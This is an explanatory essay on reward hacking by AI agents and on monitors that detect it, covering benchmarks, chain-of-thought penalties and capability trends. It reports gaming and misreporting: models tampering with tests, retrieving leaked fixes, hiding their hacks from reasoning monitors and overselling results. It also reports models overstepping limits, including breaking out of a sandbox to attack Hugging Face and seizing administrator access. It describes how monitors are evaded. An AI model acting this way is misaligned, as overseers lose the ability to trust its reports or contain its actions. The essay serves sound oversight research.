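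The real-world test is much weaker. Chang and colleagues had trouble getting data from private insurers, so they ranked American states instead, applying the method to diabetes diagnoses among 37,893 people in Medicare. States that ranked high for gaming tended to have more for-profit health care, which researchers already suspected of encouraging upcoding. But the strongest of these correlations was only 0.29, and the other four of the five they report as most positive were not statistically significant. They compared the ranking with 104 statistics, about five of which would pass the usual significance test by chance.

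The method also assumes that gaming explains every difference left after matching similar patients. If doctors in one state screen thoroughly for diabetes, they will find more real cases, and the state will appear to be gaming. Some agent will always rank first, even if all of them are honest. An auditor can use the ranking to decide where to start, but has to do the audit to find out whether anyone gamed.

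### Reading an AI agent's transcript

AI developers can keep transcripts of everything an agent does. People can't read them all, so CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses AI models as reviewers. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three models read each transcript along with a list of known cheats, the agent's score and the intended solution. Each model rates its confidence that the agent cheated from 1 to 10, and an average of 5 or more counts as a detection.

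In puzzles where an agent must break into a system to find a hidden string, the reviewers wrongly flagged legitimate solutions until CAISI showed them the intended ones. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* also describes false positives caused by unclear test rules. One test had forbidden agents to look up "any additional information" about a software flaw, although CAISI thought it reasonable to download the program's source code. Clearer rules reduced the false positives. NIST's *Background*, from CAISI's parent agency, explains that a test's validity depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood. Evaluators and their reviewers therefore can't label the cases until the evaluators have decided what they intend.

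CAISI found few cases of successful cheating by the models it had tested by 2025. On 498 programming problems, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini passed five by fitting its code to the tests, and CAISI's reviewers found no such cases for four other models. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. The reviewers confirmed each successful case by hand, but CAISI warns that they may have missed others.

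To measure how often monitors make mistakes, researchers need cases with known answers. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six fairly cheap AI models on 5,021 labelled cases from six public datasets, about half of which were gamed. Each model read a case and estimated the probability that it involved reward hacking.

The main measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen gamed case a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Qwen 3.5 Flash had the best result, 0.962.

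A monitor with a high AUROC ranks cases well, but someone still has to choose the score that triggers a flag. When Quan and colleagues set the threshold to flag cases scoring 50% or more, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrongly flagged 2.2% of honest cases and GPT-5 Nano 35%.

Two of the six datasets contain long transcripts of agents using tools over many steps. The four strongest monitors with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on these two than on the other four. Most of the drop came from missed gaming, as the share of gamed cases they caught fell by 25 to 28 points. The two datasets also differ from the others in types of gaming and labelling methods, so the number of steps may not be the only cause. Still, these two datasets are the closest of the six to the work that developers most need to monitor.

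*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces HackBench, which uses even longer transcripts, from agents doing machine-learning research. The median transcript has over a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which is a hack. Monitors have to identify the exact commands that are hacks. The best of eight models, Claude Opus 5, found 73% of the hacks on average, and 70% of the commands it flagged were hacks. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 65 out of 100, and only one other model scored above 53.

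A monitor that identifies the wrong command may still have detected a problem, so these scores probably understate how often it would flag a run that contains a hack. But every transcript in HackBench contains a hack, so the benchmark can't measure how often a monitor would flag a clean run.

### When most runs are honest

False alarms matter more when gaming is rare. Suppose an agent games 2% of its runs, and a monitor catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2.2% of honest runs, which is about as well as Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did in RH-Detect. Out of 10,000 runs, 200 are gamed, and the monitor flags 180 of them. It also flags about 216 of the 9,800 honest runs, so only about 45% of its 396 flags are correct.

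The same monitor looks much better or worse depending on how common gaming is:

| Share of runs gamed | Gamed runs flagged, per 10,000 | Honest runs flagged, per 10,000 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 110 | 98% |
| 14.1% | 1,269 | 189 | 87% |
| 2% | 180 | 216 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 220 | 4% |

The top row has a mix of cases close to that in RH-Detect, so a monitor's flags will be less reliable in ordinary use than in that test. The 14.1% is the rate at which GPT-5.4 cheated in British government cybersecurity tests, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. At that rate, most flags from such a monitor would be right.

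At 2%, a developer who automatically penalised every flagged run would penalise more honest runs than gamed ones. The monitor would have to wrongly flag only about one honest run in 500 for 90% of its flags to be right. Adding a second check is usually easier than making the monitor that accurate. If human reviewers read the 396 flagged transcripts, which are 4% of the total, and confirm 90% of the gamed ones and clear 90% of the honest ones, about 88% of the remaining flags are right. Reviewing flagged runs doesn't catch the 20 gamed runs that the monitor missed, and it helps less if the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes as the monitor.

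### Honest failures that look like gaming

Honest failures are the hardest innocent cases for a monitor, Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, argues, because they too can leave the score higher than the work deserves. Kezendirane built a task in which an agent matches orders to delivery records. Its visible score is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. Three demonstration runs with six orders each earned full marks, although the agent had got only three orders right:

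- In an honest failure, it worked through all six orders but got two quantities wrong and left out some evidence for a third.
- In one kind of cheating, it did three orders and marked all six complete.
- In another, it did three orders and removed the rest from its list.

Kezendirane labeled the runs by undoing any suspected cheating and recalculating the score. Restoring the missing orders, or clearing the false completion marks, halves the score of a run that cheated. An honest failure keeps the same score because there is nothing to undo.

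The main test used 60 runs by a small agent, including 14 with attempted cheating and 35 honest failures. Monitors saw the full record but not the labels:

| Monitor | Cheating runs flagged (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to look for the two known cheats | 13 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to look for anything that inflates the score | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, told to look for anything that inflates the score | 9 | 1 |
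| Simple program with a rule for each known cheat | 14 | 1 |

Rewording the instructions reduced one kind of error by the small model but increased the other. Gemini did better, with an AUROC of 0.80 (95% interval 0.66 to 0.93) when Kezendirane compared cheating runs with honest failures that had inflated scores. That is well below the 0.960 that a version of the same model achieved in RH-Detect. The tasks differ and Kezendirane's comparison included only 14 cheating runs, but the gap suggests that testing a monitor on easier honest cases may overstate how well it detects cheating.

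When the cheats were known, the simple program beat every AI model. Developers should probably write exact rules for known exploits where they can, and use AI monitors for the rest.

### Testing whether a good score survives

Real success can be checked in a similar way, by removing whatever might have inflated the score and measuring again. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, do this for text that an AI judge scores. They rewrite an answer in a different format, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headings, while keeping its meaning. Separately, they change the content and keep the format. If F is the drop in score from changing the format and C the drop from changing the content, they calculate roughly

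G = F / (F + C).

A value near 1 means the score depended mostly on format. In one example, a judge gave 8.2 out of 10 to a repetitive summary full of headings and bullet points, and 8.1 to a clear, concise one. Human raters gave them 5.1 and 7.9. Reformatting lowered the repetitive summary's score much more than the concise one's, so the test could distinguish them even though the judge's original scores were nearly the same.

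Across 1,200 human-labelled answers, about 74% of the full system's flags were right, and it found about 79% of the gaming. Its weakness is that somebody must guess what the agent is exploiting. For example, changing the format won't expose an invented source. The Chicago retest didn't depend on such a guess, because it closed off nearly every way of cheating at once.

### Gaming that nobody has labelled

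All these accuracy figures come from gaming that somebody had found, provoked or planted. HackBench contains 128 transcripts with planted hacks and 41 with natural ones. It found the natural candidates by screening transcripts with GPT-5.6 Sol, so any natural hack that the model missed is not in the benchmark.

Kezendirane tested monitors on a cheat that none of their instructions named. The agent raised the share of orders marked complete by adding orders from outside its assignment to the list and completing them. Gemini flagged none of 25 such runs, even when told to look for anything that inflated the score. Its explanations usually described the extra orders correctly but didn't treat them as manipulation. The program with two rules also missed all 25.

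Given the plain record of the agent's actions, the small Llama model flagged all 25 gaming runs and none of 25 honest runs. But in every explanation, it wrongly accused the agent of removing required orders. A human reviewer who checked that accusation would have found it false and might well have dismissed the flag.

Training a monitor on known cases doesn't reliably prepare it for new ones either. Quan and colleagues trained a small model on five of their six datasets and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. Training raised the model's AUROC on five of the held-out datasets but lowered it from 0.87 to 0.73 on the other. When they trained it on free-form answers, it scored 0.997 on other free-form answers but 0.445 on multiple-choice questions, which is worse than chance.

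AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, manually reviews the transcripts behind its published capability results. It reports that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated in those results without being caught. But it would have reported the same thing if a cheat had fooled every reviewer.

The best way to find out would be to audit a random sample of the runs that a monitor had passed. The auditors would need better evidence than a second reading of the same transcript, so they could repeat the task on new data in a sealed environment or have an expert examine the finished work. The sample must be large when missed gaming is rare. In the earlier example, 20 of the 9,604 unflagged runs are gamed, so an auditor would have to check about 1,400 of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Chicago's random group was far too small for this. If 3% of the unsuspected classes had cheated,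 a sample of 24 would contain no cheating classes almost half the time.

Testing a monitor on planted examples of new kinds of gaming takes less work. People who haven't seen the monitor's instructions could invent exploits and mix them with honest successes and honest failures, so that the test measures both misses and false alarms. The test would still cover only the gaming people can think of. If a monitor did well on the planted cases but the random audits kept finding gaming it had missed, agents would probably be using methods the testers had not imagined.

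## Does penalising detected gaming remove it or hide it?

Tests on fixed sets of labelled cases measure a detector's accuracy when being flagged has no consequences for the agent. Once a principal penalises whatever the detector flags, the detector becomes part of the incentive, and agents can game it as they gamed the original proxy. Some researchers conclude that penalties mainly teach agents to hide their gaming. Others point to cases where penalties improved conduct, such as among Gujarat's most polluting factories.

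The principal may not be able to tell these outcomes apart. If an agent games a share h of its tasks and the detector misses a share m of that gaming, the principal finds gaming in a share

h(1 − m)

of tasks. Suppose an agent games 25% of its tasks and the detector misses a fifth of this, so the principal finds gaming in 20% of tasks. After a period of penalties, the figure drops to 2%. Gaming may have fallen to 2.5% of tasks, with the detector working as well as before. But the agent may also be gaming 25% of its tasks still, with the detector now missing 92% of it. To find out which, the principal needs an estimate of h that doesn't come from the detector.

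### The Shipman argument

The case of Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered his patients, illustrates the fear that people respond to penalties by hiding what they do. A statistical analysis of old death records would have exposed him, but Bevan and Hood think a murderer who knew the threshold for suspicion would probably have stayed below it.

Nobody can test this conjecture, and it leaves out a possible benefit. To stay below a threshold for deaths, Shipman would have had to kill fewer people, so even a published threshold might have saved some of his victims. If an agent can escape a detector only by gaming less, the detector can limit the harm without raising an alarm. The charts of ambulance response times did not protect patients in this way, because a control room could have avoided the telltale spike at 8 minutes by spreading its false times more evenly, without reaching any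 patient sooner.

This is one reason Bevan and Hood want inspectors to visit as well. Staff at the Bristol Royal Infirmary were distressed by what was happening in children's heart surgery, and might have told a visitor what no one could learn from statistics alone.

### Penalising a model's written reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text can expose reward hacking because a model may write that it plans to tamper with a test. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, but changes in training may destroy the advantage.

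Penalising a model when its reasoning shows plans to cheat can fail to stop the cheating and instead lead the model to conceal it in its reasoning. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied such penalties in March 2025, and *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) summarises their finding this way.

Google found the same effect by accident. In one small training run, which was not part of any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts mistakenly covered the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

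- Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features associated with reward hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions.
- The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacking about as often as before, so the penalty probably explains why it stopped in the penalised run.

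If the 26% rise is a fair guide to the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start of training had become 126 by the end. The model didn't mention about 46 of these in its reasoning, compared with 11 at the start, while the number it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. A monitor that relied on the reasoning would have reported a tenth fewer hacks when there were a quarter more. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

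Such accidents don't always do measurable damage. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Its analysis, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, found no clear sign that the reasoning had become harder to monitor, but could not rule out subtler effects. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* agrees that OpenAI's evidence rules out a huge and obvious effect. It argues that serious damage is still possible, because the reasoning may have influenced the grader too weakly for OpenAI to notice but strongly enough to change what the models write. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports similar mistakes at Anthropic.

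### The Qwen experiment

Penalties for actions have had better results. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes an example from Alibaba's Qwen team, which was training a coding model to fix real software bugs. The team had already deleted later fixes from the projects' histories and cut off network access where tasks didn't need it. These precautions stopped some kinds of cheating from helping. When the model tampered with the program that ran the tests, it passed 41% of the time, compared with 60% across all runs. But it passed 72% of the time in the 4% of runs where it retrieved an existing solution.

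The team therefore added a monitor that checks the full log of each run, including commands, network requests, opened files and edits. It looks for suspicious patterns from a list, such as searching for the original fix online, and a match lowers the model's reward. Periodically during training, an AI reviewer reads a sample of recent runs and adds any recurring new tricks to the list.

The table shows how many problems the model solved on three sets of tests after training without the monitor and with it:

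| Test set | Solved, flagged as hacked | Solved, not flagged | All solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 41.4% → 0.7% | 36.5% → 65.0% | 77.8% → 65.7% |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 23.8% → 0.8% | 50.7% → 66.3% | 74.5% → 67.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 20.6% → 0.1% | 33.4% → 50.3% | 54.0% → 50.4% |
| Average | 28.57% → 0.56% | 40.22% → 60.53% | 68.8% → 61.1% |

The team also removed training tasks with unclear instructions or unsuitable tests, but these figures compare models trained with and without the monitor.

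The weakness of this result is that the same monitor set the penalties and decided which solutions counted as hacked. Any hack it missed counted as clean, so a model that had learned to evade it completely would have appeared never to hack.

The last column suggests that at least some of the hacking stopped, because the share of problems solved fell to 61%. If the model had hacked as often as before but escaped notice, it would still have solved about 69%. The drop doesn't show whether the extra 20 percentage points of unflagged solutions came from honest work or hidden hacking.

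Honest work probably explains most of them. Without the monitor, the model came to rely on shortcuts and its clean solutions declined sharply late in training, which made the monitored model look better by comparison. In Thaman's hardening experiment, too, models deprived of shortcuts could usually do the task honestly. And retrieving an existing fix always leaves some entry in the log, so to cheat undetected a model would have to find a route that the list didn't cover and the AI reviewer didn't recognise.

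The Qwen team could check this by retesting both models in a sealed environment, with no network and no existing fixes within reach. Each model would then lose only the solutions it had retrieved rather than worked out itself.

### Random errors and exploitable errors

Wong and colleagues could count hidden hacks because they knew the loophole in advance. They gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, programming problems whose test function it could overwrite with its own. Code that ran earned 0.5 points, and passing the tests earned another 3. In all ten training runs without a monitor, the model learned to hack.

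They then tried deducting points whenever a monitor flagged an answer. One monitor was a larger AI model acting as a judge, and the other was a probe, a small program trained to recognise reward hacking from the internal activity of the model being trained. In most runs, the model still learned to hack. The researchers also made artificial monitors by taking the true labels and reversing some at random. Artificial monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy matched or outperformed real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training.

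The explanation seems to be that a model can exploit errors that follow a pattern but not random ones. Suppose that the penalty is 3 points, a hack always passes, and the monitor judges every answer correctly with probability a. A hack then earns an average of

0.5 + 3 − 3a.

If an honest attempt succeeds with probability s, it earns an average of

0.5 + 3s − 3(1 − a).

Honest work earns more points than hacking when the model's success rate, s, is more than twice the monitor's error rate, 1 − a. With a 90% accurate monitor and a success rate of 35%, an honest attempt earns 1.25 points and a hack earns 0.80. The model can't lower a if the monitor's errors are random, but if they follow a pattern, it can learn to produce the kinds of hack that the monitor tends to pass, for which a is much lower.

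The formula also suggests why easier problems help. At a success rate of 20%, the monitor must be more than 90% accurate for honesty to earn more than hacking, but at 49% an accuracy of about 76% is enough. Wong and colleagues found that easier problems reduced hacking even without a monitor, when a hack always earned more. After they raised the initial success rate from 20% to 49%, the model learned to hack in only 60% of unmonitored runs.

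Reassuring text helped some hacks get past the judge. A block of explanation followed the code in 5% of hacks without monitoring and 29% with it, and the judge was slightly less likely to recognise such hacks. These correlations were weak, so they explain only part of the judge's failure. When the probe monitored the model, the model first switched to hacks that the probe had never recognised well. Later in training, the model's internal activity changed so that the probe responded less to the same text.

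### How the design of a penalty matters

An earlier round of these experiments, in December 2025, was more encouraging. When the researchers penalised hacks using the true labels, hacking almost disappeared, and the model learned to program better than one trained without the loophole. A probe that was about 80% accurate during training prevented hacking in all three runs, while with an artificial monitor that was 90% accurate, the model learned to hack in one run in three. More accurate monitors improved the model's programming, because they penalised fewer honest answers, but they did not significantly reduce hacking.

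The later experiments lasted twice as long and used ten runs instead of three. Their main probe was also trained on different kinds of tasks, whereas the earlier one was trained on the same kind of programming problem. The change in results may therefore be due to longer training, a worse probe or luck in the earlier runs.

A developer can also discard flagged attempts from training. This gives the model less information about what the monitor flags, but it leaves caught hacks unpenalised while missed ones still earn full reward. In the earlier round, penalties prevented more hacking than discarding did, though they harmed programming performance slightly more. When the judge was right only about half the time, the model learned to hack in two of the three runs that discarded flagged attempts.

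Discarding can also fail suddenly. Suppose the monitor misses 13 hacks in 256 attempts (about 5%) and discards 200 of the other attempts. Those 13 hacks now make up almost a quarter of what remains, and all of them earned full marks, so training pushes the model strongly towards hacking.

In the later experiments, discarding attempts helped when a probe chose which ones to discard, but not when a judge did. The advantage with the probe was that the model's internal activity did not shift to avoid it, although the model still found hacks that the probe had never recognised.

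The effect also depended on the size and frequency of the penalties. When penalties were small or rare, the model learned to hack anyway and had no need to evade the monitor. Larger and more frequent penalties suppressed more hacking but led to more evasion. In the harshest version, which doubled the penalty and scaled it to the monitor's score, 40% of runs ended with a model that gave only wrong answers while avoiding detection.

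Researchers can also build the monitor directly into the calculation that adjusts the model, instead of deducting points from its score. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) compared the two methods. After training with deductions, hacking stayed low and the monitors still flagged nearly all of a fixed set of hacked answers. After training with the direct method, none of the four monitors flagged any of the same answers, in three runs each. The direct method gives the training procedure exact information about which internal changes will stop the monitor from flagging hacks, while a deduction gives only rough information. Wong and colleagues found that rough information can be enough, so using deductions reduces the risk of training the model to evade the monitor but doesn't eliminate it.

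Wong and colleagues used their findings to design better penalties for two other tasks. They made the monitors flag answers more readily, added easier problems, and used either a more capable judge or a probe that discarded the attempts it flagged. One task rewarded a medical chatbot for agreeing with patients' mistaken guesses about their illness. Both improved monitors reduced this flattery to the level of a model trained without the faulty reward. The other task rewarded detailed biographies, and the model had learned to invent facts. The improved judge cut this hacking by 86 percentage points, but the improved probe cut it by only 9. Since the researchers measured hacking separately from the monitors' flags, these results show that penalties can remove gaming as well as hide it.

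### What an agent must give up to avoid detection

Penalties seem more likely to remove gaming when the agent can't satisfy the detector without giving up the gain. A model can leave a sentence out of its reasoning and hack just as well. It can also add a reassuring explanation to its output, as Qwen3-4B did. But it can't download an existing fix without making a network request. The spam filter that Hardt and colleagues designed relied on the same difference, since a spammer can change a post's length but can't remove the link without defeating the post's purpose.

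*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* analyses training by separating the reward for a model's output from the reward for its reasoning. If the output reward favours a hack and the reasoning reward penalises mentioning it, the model gets the most reward by hacking and leaving the hack out of its reasoning. If the output reward penalises the hack itself, the model gains nothing by leaving it out unless doing so also helps to deceive whatever checks the output.

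This is a reason to penalise actions rather than reasoning. But Wong and colleagues cite work by Jacob Drori and colleagues, who found that training on outputs alone can also lead to more concealment in a model's reasoning.

### Detectors kept out of training

A developer can use one detector to set penalties and keep a second out of training, so that the model is never rewarded for evading the second. Google and OpenAI both aim to keep detectors that read the model's written reasoning out of training. If a monitor of actions used in training raises fewer and fewer alarms while hacks still appear in the reasoning, the model has probably learned to evade that monitor.

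The detector that stays out of training should be as different as possible from the one that sets the penalties. Wong and colleagues examined three training runs in which Qwen3 235B was the judge and its accuracy fell by 43%. On the same answers, the accuracy of three other AI judges that had played no part in training fell by 30% to 34%. All four judges used the same instructions and may have shared the same weaknesses. A second judge of this kind would have given the developer little warning.

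A low rate of hacking doesn't prove that a detector still works, either. The researchers also trained a probe on examples of the exact loophole in the programming task. Penalising what it detected suppressed hacking in new runs, but the model's internal activity shifted to avoid the probe about as much as in the runs where the original probe had failed. The new probe would therefore have been less reliable for monitoring the finished model than the low rate of hacking suggested.

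A detector also stops being an independent check if developers keep changing the training until the detector no longer flags anything, even if its output is never used to score the model.

Human institutions can also keep some evidence separate from their penalties. The researchers in Gujarat measured factories' pollution separately from the audits that could lead to penalties, and the Chicago retest did not depend on the answer patterns that had raised suspicion.

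### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Wong and colleagues distinguished removal from hiding, but only for one small model that didn't write out its reasoning and for flaws they already knew. The Qwen team trained a model on realistic software work but had no independent count of its hacks. A stronger experiment would combine the realistic tasks with an independent count:

1. Researchers take a capable model that reasons in writing and give it realistic tasks, some of which contain planted loopholes. Each loophole leaves a trace that the monitors don't look for. A leaked solution might include a harmless but unnecessary line of code, for instance, which an honest solution would almost never contain.
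2. They train separate copies with no penalty, with penalties for actions, with penalties for reasoning, and with flagged attempts discarded.
3. They count hacks by the traces. This count never affects a model's score or the choice of which models to keep.
4. They test the finished models on new tasks, including some with unfamiliar loopholes and some where the model has good reason to believe that nobody is monitoring it.

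If penalties remove gaming, the traces will become rare and the monitors will still flag most of the hacks that remain. If they hide it, the traces will stay common but the monitors will stop flagging hacks. The unmonitored tasks would reveal a model that has learned only when it is likely to be caught, because it would game little under observation and much more when it believed nobody was watching.

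The experiment would need many training runs, because whether a model discovers a loophole depends partly on chance. If the model doesn't learn to hack in any of three runs, the true chance that it would in a given run could still be as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level. Ten runs without hacking would lower that limit to 26%, and about 60 would lower it below 5%.

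## Do defences hold against more capable agents?

A defence that stops today's agents from gaming may not stop more capable ones, which are better at finding gaps the designer missed. But more capable agents can also do more of their work honestly, so they have less need to cheat.

A simple model combines these effects. Suppose an agent always tries the honest way first and looks for a shortcut only if that fails. If it can do a share s of its tasks honestly, and finds a shortcut in a share f of the rest, it games a share

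(1 − s)f

of all its tasks. With some invented numbers:

| Agent | Can do the task honestly (s) | Finds a shortcut if it looks (f) | Gaming on ordinary tasks | Gaming on impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | 10% | 8% | 10% |
| Middling | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Strong | 90% | 90% | 9% | 90% |

As agents improve, gaming rises and then falls on ordinary tasks, but only rises on tasks that nobody can do honestly. It also keeps rising if the principal gives stronger agents harder work, as principals usually do, because s then stays the same while f grows.

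The 2025 essay *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* argues that many of the hacks it describes were too difficult for any model before 2024, so their frequency should jump once models can carry them out. The essay does not settle how further gains in capability would affect that frequency.

### Conflicting results

ImpossibleBench, a 2025 set of programming tasks, uses tests that contradict the written instructions. A model can pass only by cheating, so its pass rate is its cheating rate. According to Rogero, more capable models generally cheated more on it, except among Anthropic's Claude models. But in May 2026, Bingchen Zhao and colleagues found that more capable models hacked less overall on SpecBench, their test of coding agents on long tasks.

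Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that more capable models didn't consistently try to cheat more or less often than less capable ones. Its paper *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes tests in which models break into simulated computer systems under set rules, while an AI monitor looks for forbidden actions. Every model tried to cheat some of the time. AISI concludes that the details of a model's training matter as well as its capability.

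METR (2026) had much more trouble with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives models over 100 coding tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. It then estimates the model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. The estimate of Sol's ability depends almost entirely on how METR counts such attempts:

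| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating attempts as failures understates a model's ability if it could have done the task honestly, and excluding them removed all the data on several of the longest tasks.

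Cursor's June 2026 audit of Claude Opus 4.8 Max, which found that 63% of successful attempts had retrieved a known fix, also compared generations of models. In 57% of all 731 attempts, the model found the fix on the public web, and in 9% it found it in the project's own version history. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports what happened when Cursor deleted the history and blocked the network, apart from the sites that supply standard software packages. These are the results on one set of problems, with each model at its highest effort setting:

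| Model | Solved in the ordinary set-up | Solved in the sealed set-up | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.13 |

From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, the score rose by 14.8 points in the ordinary set-up but by only 6.0 in the sealed one. Most of the apparent progress therefore seems to have come from looking up answers, although the lack of network access may also have hindered some honest work. The gap between the two set-ups did not grow for OpenAI's models. It was 3.8 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.4 for GPT-5.5.

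The audit also suggests that agents cheat even on problems they could solve honestly. It covered a different set of problems, SWE-bench Pro, and Opus 4.8 Max solved 87.1% of them in the ordinary set-up. If the agent retrieved 63% of those solutions, it passed about 55% of all the problems by cheating. Sealing the environment cut its score by only 14.1 points, to 73.0%, so it could apparently have solved about three-quarters of the retrieved problems itself. A stronger agent may still take the shortcut because it is quicker, so the model above, in which agents try the honest way first, is too optimistic.

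### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. ImpossibleBench holds s at zero, so greater capability can only help a model find shortcuts. On a test that stronger models can pass honestly, they may cheat less often, which could explain the SpecBench result. In Thaman's benchmark, all 13 models cheated more on harder versions of the same tasks. People also cheat more when honest success is harder, as teachers of low-achieving classes did in Chicago.

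AISI once misconfigured a test, which made the task impossible. The model being tested was so persistent that it wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

Researchers also differ on what counts as cheating. Cursor counts copying a published fix, but a programmer who did the same at work might be doing the job well. Jain accepts that some tests should allow such copying. Cursor also saw more attempts to cheat when it told the model to keep working without stopping.

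Training affects how willing a model is to use a shortcut it has found. Claude was the exception to the upward trend on ImpossibleBench, yet at Cursor it was Claude's use of retrieved answers that grew. OpenAI's models had small gaps at Cursor, while Sol set METR's record. Because results can reverse like this, a rate from one test is a poor guide to the rate on another, and only comparisons within a single test are much use for finding a trend.

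### Models released since September 2026

The newest models cheat much less on some tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. One scenario asks an agent to free up space in a shared store of files. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that did so by deleting a large file another team was still using, and then filed no report. The results in early December were:

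| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide, ranging from 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. Even so, the best models do far better than the worst, and some of the most capable models are among the best. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that capability alone drives cheating.

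OpenAI reports a similar improvement on more realistic work. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, monitors flagged GPT-6 Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as they flagged Sol.

The low rates may partly reflect an ability to recognise tests. Fable 5.2 also did well on another benchmark, cheating in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best. But *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that, in one task with an obvious temptation, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely changed Fable 5.1's rate, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

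Some of Fable 5.2's cheating was also hard to spot. It claimed that its solutions used slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the difference mattered. On first reading, peralice believed Fable 5.2 and thought the graders had flagged honest work.

In June, METR found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR wrote that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. The figures from Gray Swan could reflect either better behaviour or better concealment. OpenAI's simulation is somewhat better evidence of real improvement because it resembles everyday work, but OpenAI lists models' awareness of being evaluated as a limitation.

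### When designers close one route

Agents often respond to a blocked shortcut by looking for another. Rogero reports that in early 2026 the Qwen team blocked certain actions on GitHub, the website where many projects keep their code, and its agents tried to get around the block with other commands. In a more serious case, OpenAI's models gained administrator control of an internal software system, which the company discovered only when the system crashed in early July. OpenAI revoked the access and patched the flaws, but within days the models had found a new way to use the same system.

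A list of forbidden actions is a weak defence against a capable agent, because the designer has to anticipate every way to cheat. Cursor's sealed set-up instead blocks all network access except to an approved list of sites, so an agent gains nothing by thinking of a website the designer didn't anticipate.

Even this kind of defence can fail if the software that enforces it has flaws. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment that was supposed to be offline and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on a cybersecurity test. An agent that is good at finding flaws in software is also good at finding them in the software that confines it. AISI had built its systems securely enough to withstand a similar attempt, but has since strengthened them.

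### Cheating in real coding sessions

Test designers choose tasks that tempt an agent to cheat, so the rates of cheating in tests don't show how often it happens in ordinary work. The research organisation Transluce examined transcripts of real coding sessions and published its results in August 2026. It looked for agents lying about whether they had succeeded, which it calls overselling, and for agents weakening the processes meant to monitor or review their work. Rogero reports that Transluce found high rates of both, and that the behaviour was flagrant or highly consequential in nearly 2% of the transcripts.

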